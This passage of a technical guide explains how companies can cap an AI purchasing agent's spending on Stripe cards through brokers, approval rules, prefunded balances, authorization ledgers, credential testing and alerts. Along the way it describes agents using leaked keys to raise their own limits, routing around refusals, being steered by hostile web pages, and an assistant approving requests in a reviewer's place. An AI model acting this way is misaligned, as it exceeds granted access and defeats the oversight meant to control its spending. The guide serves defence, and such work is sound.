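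Stripe can also rotate keys on a schedule, which limits how long a forgotten copy in a log or backup keeps working. But because Stripe generates the replacement, the dashboard can reveal it afterwards, unlike a key the customer created, so scheduled rotation makes a dashboard login slightly more useful to an agent or a thief. For a broker's key, it may be better for a person to create a new one every few months and expire the old one. Someone should also do this whenever an employee with access to the key leaves.

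Stripe may limit a key's ability to make transfers or payouts, or to change where payouts go, if the key hasn't been used for any of these actions in more than 180 days. The limit doesn't cover other actions, so a key that someone forgot two years ago can presumably still create cards.

In an August 2026 notice, Stripe reminds customers that they are responsible for storing their keys safely and for the losses if someone misuses one.

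## Requiring a person to approve new cards and higher limits

An agent without a management key will sometimes need more money for a good reason. It can ask through the broker's `request_increase` operation, and a person decides whether to approve the request, as with card limits at Mercury and purchases through Link. Stripe's own approval system doesn't appear to be a substitute for the broker here, because its documented list of actions doesn't include card limits.

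### How Stripe's approval rules work

An approval rule makes Stripe hold a request until a reviewer agrees to it. According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, an administrator creates a rule in the dashboard:

1. Choose the action that triggers the rule, such as creating a refund.
2. Add any conditions. The rule can apply only above a certain amount, only to team members or agent-tagged keys, or only when requests arrive faster than a set rate.
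3. Choose whether Stripe holds the action for approval or blocks it outright.
4. Choose the reviewers, by name or by role.
5. Activate the rule.

Stripe emails only reviewers listed individually in the rule. If the rule lists only the "Administrator" role, a request may go unseen until someone opens the dashboard, and it expires after 14 days.

When an agent-tagged key triggers a rule, Stripe returns an `approval_required` error and automatically creates an approval request. The agent can then add a reason to the request. Stripe's example adds the reason using a secret key, which the agent shouldn't have, so a developer should test whether the agent's own key works. If the reviewer approves, Stripe completes the action without another call from the agent. The agent's instructions should explain the `approval_required` error, because an agent that mistakes it for an ordinary failure may look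 for another way to get the same result.

Nobody can approve their own request, but Stripe treats an agent's key as separate from the account's administrator, so even a business with one team member can use approval rules for its agent.

### The card actions that Stripe's rules leave out

| Action | Can a rule cover it? | Is it on the default list for agent-tagged keys? |
|---|---|---|
| Open a card, unfreeze it or raise its limit | Not listed | No |
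| Add a cardholder or raise its limit | Not listed | No |
| Top up the Issuing balance | Not listed | No |
| Add or change a bank account | Yes | No |
| Send an outbound payment, outbound transfer or payout | Yes, for agent-tagged keys only | Yes |
| Invite an administrator | Yes | No |
| Create, change or delete an approval rule | Yes | No |

The agent in the worked example could therefore raise its limit from $200 to $3,000 without review if its tagged key had `issuing_card_write`. If the key also had permission to send money, a bank transfer would need a reviewer's approval by default.

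The default rules also cover refunds, cancelled subscriptions and currency conversions. Stripe says in its guide to API keys that they cover "account configuration changes" too, but nothing on the list of defaults fits that description. A company should check its own settings and add rules for bank accounts, new administrators and changes to the rules themselves. Without a rule for rule changes, anyone with one administrator's login could delete the other rules.

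Approval rules offer little protection against an agent using a key it finds. The default rules apply only to agent-tagged keys, and no rule can cover payouts or outbound payments made with any other key.

For card limits, a company on Stripe has to keep `issuing_card_write` away from the agent and handle approvals separately. If the company has only one or two agents, a person can raise limits in the dashboard when asked. With more agents, the broker can collect the requests and make each change after a person approves it.

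### Confirmation in Stripe's MCP server

Stripe's MCP server has a separate check, called human confirmation, for agents that connect with a person's own Stripe login. It covers actions such as refunds, currency conversions, payments from a Treasury account and transfers between balances. The agent gives the person a link to review the details in the dashboard. If the person approves within 24 hours, the agent receives an approval token, but according to Stripe the person still has to tell the agent to try again. The retry needs no further confirmation.

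Confirmation depends on the action. Creating a refund through `stripe_api_write` requires it, but other changes made with the same tool don't. A company whose account can create cards through the server should test whether creating one triggers confirmation.

The person who confirms is the one the agent is working for. They can catch the agent's mistakes, but an employee who wants the agent to pay a private bill can confirm the payment without anyone else's approval.

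### Approval prompts in the agent's own software

Many agent programs ask the user before they run a command or call a tool. These prompts are settings on the agent's side, and the issuer has no part in them. The issuer receives the same API request whether the user has left the prompts on or switched them off.

Approval settings can also restrict an agent less than their names suggest. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking when set to "Needs approval", apparently because an automatic reviewer had allowed it. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, and the agent opened Gmail there, although Gmail access required approval elsewhere in the product. Both products may have changed since.

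A prompt may also show the reviewer too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributes 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 cases, the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. One prompt was a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which could do anything the script contained. A prompt to run a script that raises a card limit could be just as uninformative.

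Prompts are still worth having, and some agent software lets a company make them harder to avoid. In Claude Code, a coding agent, administrators can use managed settings, which users can't override, to disable the mode that skips prompts. A rule that denies a tool applies in every mode, including that one, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*. A company could use such a rule to deny the tools that open cards or raise limits.

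| | Stripe approval rule | Stripe MCP confirmation | Prompt in the agent's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | Stripe | Stripe | The agent's software |
| Who approves | A reviewer other than the requester | The person whose login the agent uses | Usually the agent's user |
| Time to respond | 14 days | 24 hours | Depends on the software |
| After approval | Stripe completes the action | The agent retries with a token | The agent's software makes the call |
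| Does it cover a higher card limit? | Not listed | Not listed | Only if the settings cover the call |

### A request to raise a limit from $200 to $500

On the 20th of the month, the agent has spent $150 of its $200 and needs to buy a monitor for a new employee. The monitor costs $320 with delivery and tax. The agent calls `request_increase` with the amount $500 and the reason "Monitor for new employee, $320 in total."

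The broker adds everything else the reviewer needs:

| What the reviewer sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Agreed budget: $200 a month for office equipment | The company's own record |
| Proposed change: monthly limit on the agent's card from $200 to $500 | The broker |
| Effect: the agent could spend $350 more this month, instead of $50 | Stripe's card and purchase records |
| Other increases and new cards this month: none | The broker's record |
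| End of the increase: 23:00 UTC on the last day of the month | The broker |
| "Monitor for new employee, $320 in total" (unverified) | The agent |

There is some evidence that this much detail helps. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each from an agent, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the exact details of the action approved 43.3%, and those who also saw the user's original instructions and a full log approved 32.5%. A fourth group saw the same facts as the third, but with the combined effect stated in one sentence, and approved 24.2%.

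The last step may be due to chance, since each group had only 20 people and the estimated difference ranges from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point worsening. The safer displays also led people to refuse slightly more legitimate requests and took longer to read, though an extra 20 seconds seems acceptable for a rare decision about money.

If the reviewer approves, the broker reads the card again before changing it. If the limit is no longer $200, or another increase has gone through, the broker cancels the request and requests approval again, because the reviewer approved a different change. Otherwise, the broker sends the new limit and notifies the agent.

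Stripe's request log will show that the broker's key changed the card, but not who approved it. The broker therefore has to record the request, what the reviewer saw, the reviewer's name and decision, the time, and the old and new limits. It should keep this record where the agent can't edit it.

The increase also needs an end date, which a Stripe limit doesn't have. Stripe's monthly count restarts at midnight UTC on the 1st, and if the limit is still $500 then, the agent can spend $500 in the new month. The broker can avoid this by lowering the limit to $200 an hour earlier. If the broker lowered it as soon as Stripe approved the monitor purchase, the agent's $470 of purchases would already exceed the limit, and the card would decline every charge until the 1st, including any subscription.

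For a single purchase like this one, it is simpler for the reviewer to approve a single-use card for $320 than to raise the limit. The new card closes after the purchase, and the agent keeps the $50 on its usual card. If the order falls through, the broker should cancel the new card after a day or two. Raising the limit makes more sense when the agent has several extra purchases to make that month.

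### Reviewers who approve by habit

People who answer many approval requests tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. In the largest measurement, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command in place of a normal prompt partway through a coding session.

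Only 13.6% of the testers refused the dangerous command when asked to approve it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual prompts with that reviewer, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. Still, a check that misses more than four in five dangerous commands could be much better.

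Fatigue is only part of the reason people approve actions they shouldn't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of those seven actions. Eleven of them let the assistant buy a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested. Eighteen prompts are hardly enough to tire anyone, but small purchases that look useful are easy to approve without much thought.

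A second group in the same experiment first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose "ask", saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, and approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that reached them. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some of this group separately and their rules determined which prompts they saw, but it gives a company reason to doubt that reducing the number of prompts will be enough alone.

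A company can do several things about this:

- Set the normal limit high enough for an ordinary month, so that a request for more is unusual.
- Have the broker refuse requests that nobody should approve, such as any limit above $1,000, without asking a person. Stripe's "block" setting does this for the actions its rules cover.
- Make the reviewer type the new limit instead of clicking a button.
- Treat silence as a refusal, and let requests expire after two days, by which time the price or the need may have changed.

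An automatic reviewer could also check each request first, since it has a better record than people at spotting danger. It could refuse requests, but only a person could approve them. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Reasons written by the agent

The agent writes its own reason for requesting more money, and if a hostile web page controls the agent, that reason can be very convincing. In an experiment reported in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people completed everyday and professional tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the deception. In some scenarios, technical experts did worse than other participants because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to what it produced.

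The reviewer should be able to decide without relying on the agent's claims. In the example, the reviewer can get the current limit and the spending so far from Stripe's records, and the agreed budget from the company's own record. The claim about a new employee needs a separate check, such as asking that employee's manager. To confirm the price, the reviewer should search for the shop independently rather than follow a link in the agent's message, since an attacker could control the linked page.

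Li and colleagues found that warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and were easy to verify. An approval screen can meet both conditions if it stops the reviewer, shows the question "The agent says this is for a new employee. Who confirmed that?" and requires a name, provided the named person is easy to reach. A general notice that agents can make mistakes doesn't interrupt the reviewer or give them anything easy to verify.

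### Many small increases

Companies often approve small requests automatically to reduce the reviewer's workload. If the broker grants any increase of up to $50 without a person's approval, six requests can take the limit from $200 to $500. An agent may do this just by asking for what each purchase requires, without any hostile intent.

Stripe's rate condition helps with this for the actions its rules cover. Only one active rule can apply to an action, so the company has to join the amount and rate conditions with "or" in the same rule. For example, the rule could require approval for a payment above $500 or for more than five payments a day. The agent could still send five payments of exactly $500, or $2,500 a day, without review.

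Mercury's approach to ordinary payments is better. According to Mercury's *Navigating approvals*, a company can set a daily maximum for each user, which counts payments sent that day and those still pending. Once the total exceeds the maximum, further payments need review. A broker can treat limits the same way by comparing each request with the agreed $200 rather than the current limit. If the company allows $50 of automatic increases a month, a second request for $50 that month goes to a person.

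The total must also include new cards. An agent that can't get a higher limit may ask for a second card instead, and a reviewer who sees only that request may find it reasonable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) includes an interview with a software practitioner who refused several permission requests, after which the agent continued another way. The broker should show earlier refusals next to each new request, and after two refusals it should stop accepting requests for the rest of the day.

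Leaving this arithmetic to the reviewer would be unwise. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests that depended on a chain of earlier steps, whether they saw a plain log or the version showing the combined effect.

### An agent that can act as the reviewer

If the finance manager who reviews requests has an AI assistant working in their browser, the assistant could open the approvals page and click "Approve". Stripe's ban on approving one's own request wouldn't prevent this, because the request came from the agent's key and the approval came from the manager's login. Stripe would record two parties even if the same agent had made the request and approved it.

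Reviewers' logins and login codes therefore need the same protection as administrators'. Reviewers can also answer requests in Stripe's mobile app, on a phone that no agent controls. A broker shouldn't accept a chat reply or a click on an emailed link as approval, since agents often have access to both chat and email. It can instead require the reviewer to touch a physical security key for each approval, which is much harder for software to imitate.

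An agent with an administrator's session might also try to change who the reviewers are. Stripe's approval rules for adding administrators and changing approval rules guard against this if the company turns them on and requires a different person to review each change. Mercury can require a second administrator's approval when an administrator adds another administrator, resets two-factor authentication or edits an approval rule. If a non-administrator starts one of these changes, two administrators have to approve it.

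Mercury's rules for individual payments are weaker when the person who submits a payment is also one of its approvers. Mercury skips that person but still counts them towards the required number of approvers. A two-approver rule then needs only one other person, and a one-approver rule may need nobody else. If an agent submits payments under an employee's login, that employee should therefore not be an approver.

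## Limits that hold if the agent reaches the management key

If the agent gets the management key, it can get around the card limit and any other limit that the key can change. A company might add a cardholder limit, a list of merchant categories and a limit per purchase, but a Stripe secret key can change all three. The loss then depends on how much money the key gives access to and on any rules that only a different credential can change.

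The possible damage also depends on which key leaks. In the earlier design, the broker's restricted key has only write access to cards, while a secret key can do anything in the account.

| Limit | Can the broker's key change it? | Can a secret key change it? | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefunded balance | No | Only if it can draw on a bank account or another balance | Logins to the dashboard and the bank |
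| Separate account for agent spending | No | No | A key that covers several accounts |
| Caps set by the issuer | No | No | A request to the issuer's support team |
| Independent authorization service | No | Probably | A dashboard login, or the service's own credential |

### A small prefunded balance

A company that keeps $1,000 in its Issuing balance can lose at most about that much before someone refills it, whatever the card limits are. The balance also limits payouts, which don't go through the authorization service.

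This limit holds only if the key can't add money. A company that sends money from its own bank, a method called push funding, doesn't have to link a bank account that the key could draw on. In the US, push funding is only available as a preview, according to Stripe's *Add funds to your card program*.

A US company outside the preview can link a bank account that it uses for nothing else. Someone moves $1,000 into that account when the agent needs money, and anyone with a leaked key can draw on whatever is there. The account should have no overdraft and no automatic transfers from the company's main account.

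Stripe also suggests writing a program that tops up the balance whenever it falls below a threshold. This defeats the purpose of prefunding, even if the agent never accesses the program, because it adds more money each time the agent empties the balance. A person who refills the balance by hand should first check what the last $1,000 paid for.

For an agent with a budget of $200 a month, a balance of $1,000 is generous, and $300 might be enough. But pending purchases tie up money, which is a problem when the balance is very small. If a hotel reserves $250 for a stay next week, the agent can't spend that money in the meantime.

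Stripe is testing a programme that lets customers run a negative Issuing balance and pay later. A company in that programme can't rely on its balance as a spending limit.

### A separate account for agent spending

Many companies use one Stripe account for everything, so the keys for their website and their agent's cards belong to the same account. If a company opens a second account only for issuing cards to agents, a leaked key for that account can't reach customers' payments. An agent at the shop that takes $40,000 a week could no longer move those earnings to its cards.

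Keeping the agent's cards in a separate account also helps if the main account's key leaks. A company's website key is often a secret key, and developers and their coding agents may come across it. That key can't raise the limits on cards in another account. The finance director's card should stay in the main account, where the agent's key can't change it or open new cards in the director's name.

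The separation works only if no credential gives access to both accounts. An organisation key would undo it, because it covers every account in the organisation. A platform key might too, if the company sets up the second account as a connected account, which is an account that a platform manages through Stripe. Each connected account has its own Issuing balance, but Stripe doesn't list card permissions among those that work only on the key's own account, so the platform's key can presumably manage the connected account's cards too. An independent account with its own login is safer than a connected account.

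Using a second account mostly adds administrative work. The company has to apply for card issuing again, keep a second set of records and move money between the accounts by bank transfer. It also has to keep a separate, small balance in the second account, because the whole balance is exposed if the agent reaches the management key.

### Caps that only the issuer's staff can lift

An agent with a secret key can't use the API to change limits that are outside the customer's control. These include Stripe's $10,000 cap on each purchase, Stripe's weekly ceiling on the standard programme and Marqeta's programme-wide controls.

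These limits are usually too high to protect a small budget. The $10,000 cap applies to each purchase, so five purchases could total $50,000. The $5,000 weekly ceiling is more useful, so a company that issues cards only to agents has a reason to stay on the standard programme instead of asking for higher limits. Stripe's default limit of $500 a day on new cards wouldn't hold, because anyone with write access to cards can raise it.

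A customer may be able to change its own credit limit, even though the bank appears to set it. Under Stripe's *Issuing Bank Terms*, a business charge card draws on a credit account, and the amount available is a total spending limit minus unpaid purchases and holds. But Stripe's *Post-fund your integration with Dynamic Reserves* describes a beta API that lets platforms adjust their own credit limits in real time. On an account with that feature, an agent with a leaked key might be able to raise the credit limit as well as the card limits.

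A cap that support can lift also depends on how support verifies the customer's identity. An agent that controls an administrator's login and mailbox could write to support and ask for a higher cap. A company can ask its issuer what proof of identity support requires for such a request, and whether the issuer would set a cap lower than the standard one.

### An authorization service with its own list of cards

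Real-time authorization lets a company's own server decline purchases that have passed the issuer's checks. This helps against a leaked key only if the server checks purchases against its own records. A server that relies on the card's metadata will accept whatever an agent with the management key has written there.

The service therefore needs a ledger, a small database that lists each approved card with its budget, its spending so far and any permitted merchants. Suppose the agent has spent $150 of its $200 and uses the management key to raise its card limit to $20,000. It then tries to buy a laptop for $1,500:

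1. The purchase passes Stripe's own checks if there is enough money, because the limit is now $20,000.
2. Stripe sends the purchase to the service, including the card's identifier, the amount and the merchant.
3. The service verifies Stripe's signature on the request, using a signing secret that it shares with Stripe.
4. It looks up the card in the ledger. If the card isn't there, it declines the purchase.
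5. It compares the amount with what remains of the budget in the ledger, which is $50, and declines the laptop.
6. If a purchase does fit, the service deducts it from the budget in the same database operation as the check, then approves it.

Step 4 stops an agent from spending on new cards it opens, since the service never registered them. Step 6 prevents two simultaneous purchases from both using the last $50. Without the signature check in step 3, anyone who found the service's address could send it fake purchases and use up the agent's budget.

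The service also has to read the purchase amount from the right field. Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* says the requested amount is in `pending_request` and the main `amount` field is zero until the server answers. Stripe's *Set up and manage real-time authorizations* has sample code for approving purchases up to about $10. The JavaScript version reads the pending amount, but the Ruby, PHP and Python versions read the main field. If that field is always zero at this stage, a service copied from those three samples would approve purchases of any size.

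The ledger needs its own credential, kept away from both the agent and the broker. Only a person should be able to raise a budget in the ledger. When a reviewer approves an increase, the ledger budget has to go up along with the card limit.

Brokers that open single-use cards complicate this, because someone has to register each card. The company can let the broker add cards to the ledger but not raise their shared budget. An agent with only the management key then can't register a card. An attacker who takes over the whole broker can register any number of cards but can still spend only $200 a month in total.

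### Whether the management key can switch the service off

Stripe's documentation is unclear on this. Two of its guides say that the customer sets the service's address in the dashboard's Issuing settings. But elsewhere Stripe says the customer must create a webhook endpoint that explicitly subscribes to authorization requests. *Update a webhook endpoint* lists these requests among the events an endpoint can receive, and describes an API request that can change an endpoint's address or events, or disable the endpoint.

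A company should therefore assume, until a sandbox test shows otherwise, that a secret key or a restricted key with `webhook_write` can redirect or disable the service. Disabling it would leave only Stripe's own checks, and redirecting it could be just as bad because the new server could approve everything. The broker's key can only write cards, so it shouldn't be able to do either.

Someone with a leaked key might also be able to override the service's decisions. Stripe's *Migrate to direct webhook response* describes a deprecated method in which the customer's program approves or declines a purchase through a separate API request. If Stripe receives both that request and a direct reply from the server, the API request takes priority. Stripe's permissions reference doesn't show which permission this method needs, so the company should confirm that the broker's key can't use it.

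These gaps are a good reason to expire the account's default secret key and withhold `webhook_write` from every other key. Only someone with a dashboard login could then move the service.

Reap, another company whose customers issue cards through an API, is stricter. Customers who make their own authorization decisions can't create a card until they have registered an authorization endpoint, and they can't disable or delete the endpoint afterwards. They can still change its address, so anyone with a leaked key that allows this change could point the endpoint at another server.

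### When the service misses the deadline

If Stripe gets no answer within two seconds, it approves or declines the purchase according to the account's timeout setting. The documentation doesn't specify the default, so the company has to check the setting and choose "decline". Otherwise, every outage leaves only the issuer's limits in place, and an agent with the key may have raised those. An attacker could also cause an outage by flooding the service with requests.

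With "decline" selected, legitimate purchases fail whenever the service is down. An agent that gets several unexplained declines may also start looking for another way to pay. For a purchasing agent, a few failed orders are usually better than having no independent limit during an outage.

As a middle course, Stripe's Autopilot, in public preview, applies rules agreed in advance when the customer's server is down or gives an invalid answer. Customers have to contact support to configure it. A company could ask for a rule that approves only very small purchases, if Autopilot supports one. A late or invalid answer can otherwise go unnoticed, because the purchase may show as approved. The recorded reason, `webhook_timeout` or `webhook_error`, shows that the customer's server didn't make the decision.

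Two seconds is plenty for a database lookup but not for a language model or a person. The service should also avoid calling the issuer's API before it answers, because a slow reply could use up the two seconds. Slash, which also offers an authorization webhook, allows only 1.5 seconds by default before it applies the customer's chosen fallback.

### Counting delays and late charges

None of these limits is exact. Stripe says its spending totals can lag by up to 30 seconds, so an agent with an unused $200 limit could spend $2,000 by making ten $200 purchases in quick succession, even without a management key. This is a worst case, since the delay may be shorter and Stripe's fraud checks may decline some of the purchases.

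The balance should be a more reliable limit, because Stripe reserves the money when it approves a purchase and mentions no comparable delay for it. The ledger also avoids the delay if it updates with each decision.

Late charges are harder to stop because merchants can collect more than the issuer approved. In an example in Stripe's guide to cards for agents, a merchant gets approval for $75 and collects $92, about 23% more. According to Checkout.com's *Overcapture a payment*, US restaurants can collect up to 20% above the approved amount on US Mastercards. HCB, which provides organisations with Stripe cards, tells its developers that it can't reject these charges and has to dispute them afterwards.

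Hotels often ask for extra approval instead. If a hotel reserves $100 and later adds $20 for room service, Stripe sends a new request for the $20 to the authorization service, which can decline it without cancelling the original $100.

A merchant can also collect on an approval after it expires. If the merchant takes too long to collect, Stripe releases the reserved money, and the agent may spend it on something else before the merchant collects. The ledger should therefore keep counting an expired approval for at least 31 days, the longest that any merchant normally has to collect.

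A prefunded balance limits new approvals but isn't an absolute limit on the bill. Procurify's *Spending card (negative balance)* explains that Stripe also deducts force posts, which are unapproved charges, from the Issuing balance, and that these can push it below zero.

Stripe may recover a shortfall from the company's bank account. Stripe's *Fix the negative balance on your account* describes automatic debits within two business days on eligible accounts, though it covers Stripe accounts in general and may not apply to Issuing balances. Switching to a nearly empty bank account may not prevent this, because Stripe can still debit the earlier account, according to its *Auto debit FAQ*.

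### The maximum loss in an invented example

A US company on Stripe's custom programme, which has no weekly ceiling, has one agent. The agent has a card limit of $200 a month and a cardholder limit of $3,000. Neither the agent nor anyone else has spent anything this month.

In the first version, the agent's card draws on a shared Issuing balance of $20,000, and the linked bank account holds another $50,000. In the second, the agent has a separate account prefunded with $1,000 and no other money that a key could draw on. The third version adds an authorization service with a $200 budget.

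| What the agent has and does | Shared funds | $1,000 prefunded | $1,000 prefunded, with the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card details; spreads purchases over the month | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Card details; makes ten $200 purchases within the lag | $2,000 | $1,000 | $200 |
| Broker's key; spreads purchases over the month | $3,000 | $1,000 | $200 |
| Broker's key; makes several large purchases within the lag | $20,000 | $1,000 | $200 |
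| Secret key | $70,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 if the key can disable the service |

The fourth row is the least obvious. The agent uses the broker's key to raise its card limit to $3,000, then makes six purchases of $3,000 and one of $2,000 within 30 seconds. If Stripe hasn't yet counted any of them, each is within the cardholder limit, and together they empty the $20,000 balance. With a secret key, the agent can also top up the balance from the bank, although the extra $50,000 may take up to five business days to arrive.

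These figures exclude late charges. If every merchant collected 20% more than Stripe had approved, the $1,000 loss would become $1,200 and the $200 loss would become $240. Charges without approval could add more, and Stripe gives no maximum for them.

For this company, prefunding reduces the worst loss from $70,000 to about $1,000 and needs no new software. The service saves at most another $800. A company whose agents share a balance of $50,000, because they place hundreds of orders a day, has much more to gain from the service.

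### Who pays for the agent's purchases

The company will usually bear the loss. Stripe's agreement for US spend cards makes the company responsible and liable for its authorized users' compliance with the terms. Stripe's Canadian terms, still in preview, also cover authorized users' "acts and omissions" with their cards. The Celtic Bank card terms that Yordex publishes for card users make the business that holds the account responsible for all expenses on a card.

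These clauses are about people and don't clearly cover AI agents. The Celtic Bank terms define the user as a person the business has authorized to receive and use a card. A company that gave its agent the card seems to have a weak argument that the agent was never an authorized user. Mercury's help page explicitly treats an agent's purchases like an employee's.

The company is hardly better off if the agent raised its own limit with a key it found. Nobody at the company agreed to the higher limit, but the request used a valid key, and Stripe holds customers responsible for losses from misused keys. If the company's own authorization server approved a purchase, the company would presumably find it even harder to claim that the purchase was unauthorized.

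An issuer's fraud process may not cover purchases prompted by hostile text, as is the case at Mercury. The rules also depend on the issuing bank, because Stripe has moved its rules on disputed and unauthorized purchases into the banks' terms. A company should read those terms before it gives an agent a high spending limit.

Mercury customers keep their normal dispute rights for agent purchases. A dispute is most promising when the merchant is at fault, such as by charging too much or never delivering. In Stripe's $75 example, the company disputes only the extra $17, arguing that it never authorized that part. Stripe doesn't send a dispute to the card network until the customer submits it, and the customer has 110 days after the charge clears to do so. If the agent bought a $1,500 laptop nobody wanted, returning it is probably the better option.

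## Testing the separation and watching for changes

The company will usually pay for whatever its agent buys, so it should check the separation before the agent starts spending. The check has three steps:

1. List every credential that the agent could read.
2. In the issuer's test environment, use each credential to try each request that raises the effective cap, and record whether the request fails.
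3. Compare the live keys' permissions with those of the keys that passed.

The work is done when no credential on the list can raise the cap and the live keys have no permissions that the test keys lacked.

### Trying each credential

Whoever makes the list should search the agent's machine while logged in to the agent's user account, because an administrator's account has access to different files. The list includes MCP connections and signed-in browsers as well as keys.

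Stripe's dashboard is a useful cross-check because it prompts customers to note where they put each new key when they save it. A live key without a note needs an explanation. According to Stripe, uninstalling a hosting platform's app can also leave its keys active, and they keep working until someone expires them.

A Stripe sandbox has its own keys and cards, so testers can't use a live key there. Instead, they create a sandbox key with the same permissions as the live one.

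A request can fail for reasons unrelated to permissions, such as a mistyped card identifier or an expired key. The tester should therefore send each request with the sandbox's secret key first, check that it succeeds, undo the change and send the same request with the key under test. According to Stripe, a request that lacks permission appears in the key's log as a 403 error. After any other error, the tester should correct the request and repeat the test.

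One attempt to update a card is enough to test a Stripe key, because the same permission covers every field. A broker needs more tests because it checks the contents of each request. The tester should call `lower_limit` with a higher amount, with zero, and with an unexpected field such as a time period, then send two valid requests at the same time.

At Privacy.com, where one key does everything, the only useful question is whether the agent can read the key.

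### A matrix with one failure

The results fit in a table with a row for each credential and a column for each action. This invented example is for the company with the $200 card, a $3,000 cardholder limit and a $5,000 balance:

| Credential the agent can read | Raise the card limit | Open a card | Raise the cardholder limit | Top up the balance | Change webhooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login to the broker | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
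| Reporting key | **Allowed** | **Allowed** | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Website's payment key, from an old log | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| MCP connection for customer records | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |

At first, the reporting key could only read purchases. A developer later added `issuing_card_write` so that the reporting program could freeze the card after a suspicious purchase. The freeze worked, and everyone considered the job finished. But the key is in a settings file on the agent's server, and the agent can use it to raise its monthly spending from $200 to $3,000.

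To fix this, the company removes the permission and has the reporting program call the broker's `freeze_card` operation instead. The company should also check the key's request log in case anything used the permission before it was removed.

The third step matters here because the developer may correct the sandbox key, rerun the test and get a table full of refusals while the live key still has `issuing_card_write`. Someone has to open the live key's settings and compare the two keys' permissions line by line. They can also send one live request to raise the limit on a spare, frozen card from $1 to $2. If Stripe allows it, no money is lost because the card is frozen.

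The company should repeat the test whenever it adds a credential or changes a key's permissions. The test can also settle points that Stripe's documentation leaves unclear, such as whether a key with `webhook_write` can switch off the authorization service.

The sandbox can also test the authorization service. According to Stripe's *Testing Issuing*, customers can add test funds and simulate purchases, but they must first enter a test address for the service in their Issuing settings. The tester can raise a test card's limit to $20,000 and simulate a $1,500 purchase, which the service should decline because its own ledger still has a $200 budget. Repeating the purchase with the service switched off shows whether the timeout setting is "decline".

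### What trials with an agent add

A company can also run the actual agent in a test environment and watch how it handles purchasing tasks. These trials can uncover a credential missing from the list, or a broker that still accepts a default password. They also show how the agent reacts to a refusal, so some tasks should include declined purchases and budgets that are too small. Stripe's test cards don't work at real shops, so the trials need a mock shop that simulates each purchase in the sandbox.

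Suppose the agent makes no attempt to raise its limit in *n* trials. If it makes an attempt with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

**(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n***

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 trials and no attempts, the bound is 1%. An agent that tries to raise its limit in 1% of tasks would have about a 5% chance of passing the test. At 50 tasks a day, that agent would make an attempt every other day on average. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 trials without an attempt.

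The bound also applies only to tasks like those in the trials. For example, Kaya and colleagues' 288 trials in which no agent found the superuser's password would put the rate of finding it at about 1% at most, yet agents saw it in 2.6% of trials across the whole experiment. Similarly, running one prompt 300 times reveals little about other prompts. An attacker can try many wordings and keep the one that works, so a rate measured on ordinary tasks doesn't predict the outcome of a deliberate attack. The trials also have to be repeated for each new version of the model.

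Stripe checks the key's permissions, not the reason for the request, so a key without `issuing_card_write` can't raise a card limit even if an attacker controls the agent. As long as the key's permissions stay the same, one genuine refusal is better evidence than 300 trials in which the agent never tries to raise the limit. If the matrix shows "Allowed" for a request that should be refused, no number of successful trials makes up for it.

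A decoy key can continue the experiment after the agent goes live. The company creates a live restricted key with no permissions, attaches an access policy that permits requests only from an IP address the company never uses, and leaves the key in a file the agent can read. If Stripe then notifies the company that it blocked a request made with the decoy, something has found the key and tried to use it.

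### Alerts for new cards, limits and keys

Permissions change, and someone may add a key that was never tested, so the company also needs to know when the cap moves. Stripe reports changes in two main ways. It sends webhooks, and it keeps an activity log that a program can read. Neither covers everything:

| Change | Webhook event | Activity log entry |
|---|---|---|
| New card | `issuing_card.created` | `issuing_card_created` |
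| Changed limit, categories or status | `issuing_card.updated` | `issuing_card_updated` |
| New or changed cardholder | `issuing_cardholder.created`, `issuing_cardholder.updated` | `issuing_cardholder_created`, `issuing_cardholder_updated` |
| Top-up | `topup.created`, `topup.succeeded` | Not listed |
| Transfer between balances | Not listed | `issuing_balance_transfer_created` |
| New or changed API key | Not listed | `api_key_created`, `api_key_updated` |
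| Edited approval rule | Not listed | Not listed |

The event names come from Stripe's *Types of events* and the log entries from Stripe's *Activity logs*. If the agent's keys can also send money without a card, the company should also watch for `payout.created` and `v2.money_management.outbound_payment.created`.

Edits to approval rules appear in the Stripe dashboard's Security history, which a person has to check. The company can also get an alert if it requires approval for changes to its rules. Each attempted edit then creates an approval request, for which Stripe lists the event `v2.core.approval_request.created`.

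The activity log is slower than a webhook because entries take at least 10 minutes to appear and the program reading the log adds more delay. The delay matters most for transfers from the company's main Stripe balance, which are instant in the US and have no webhook event of their own. An agent could move the money and spend it before anyone gets an alert.

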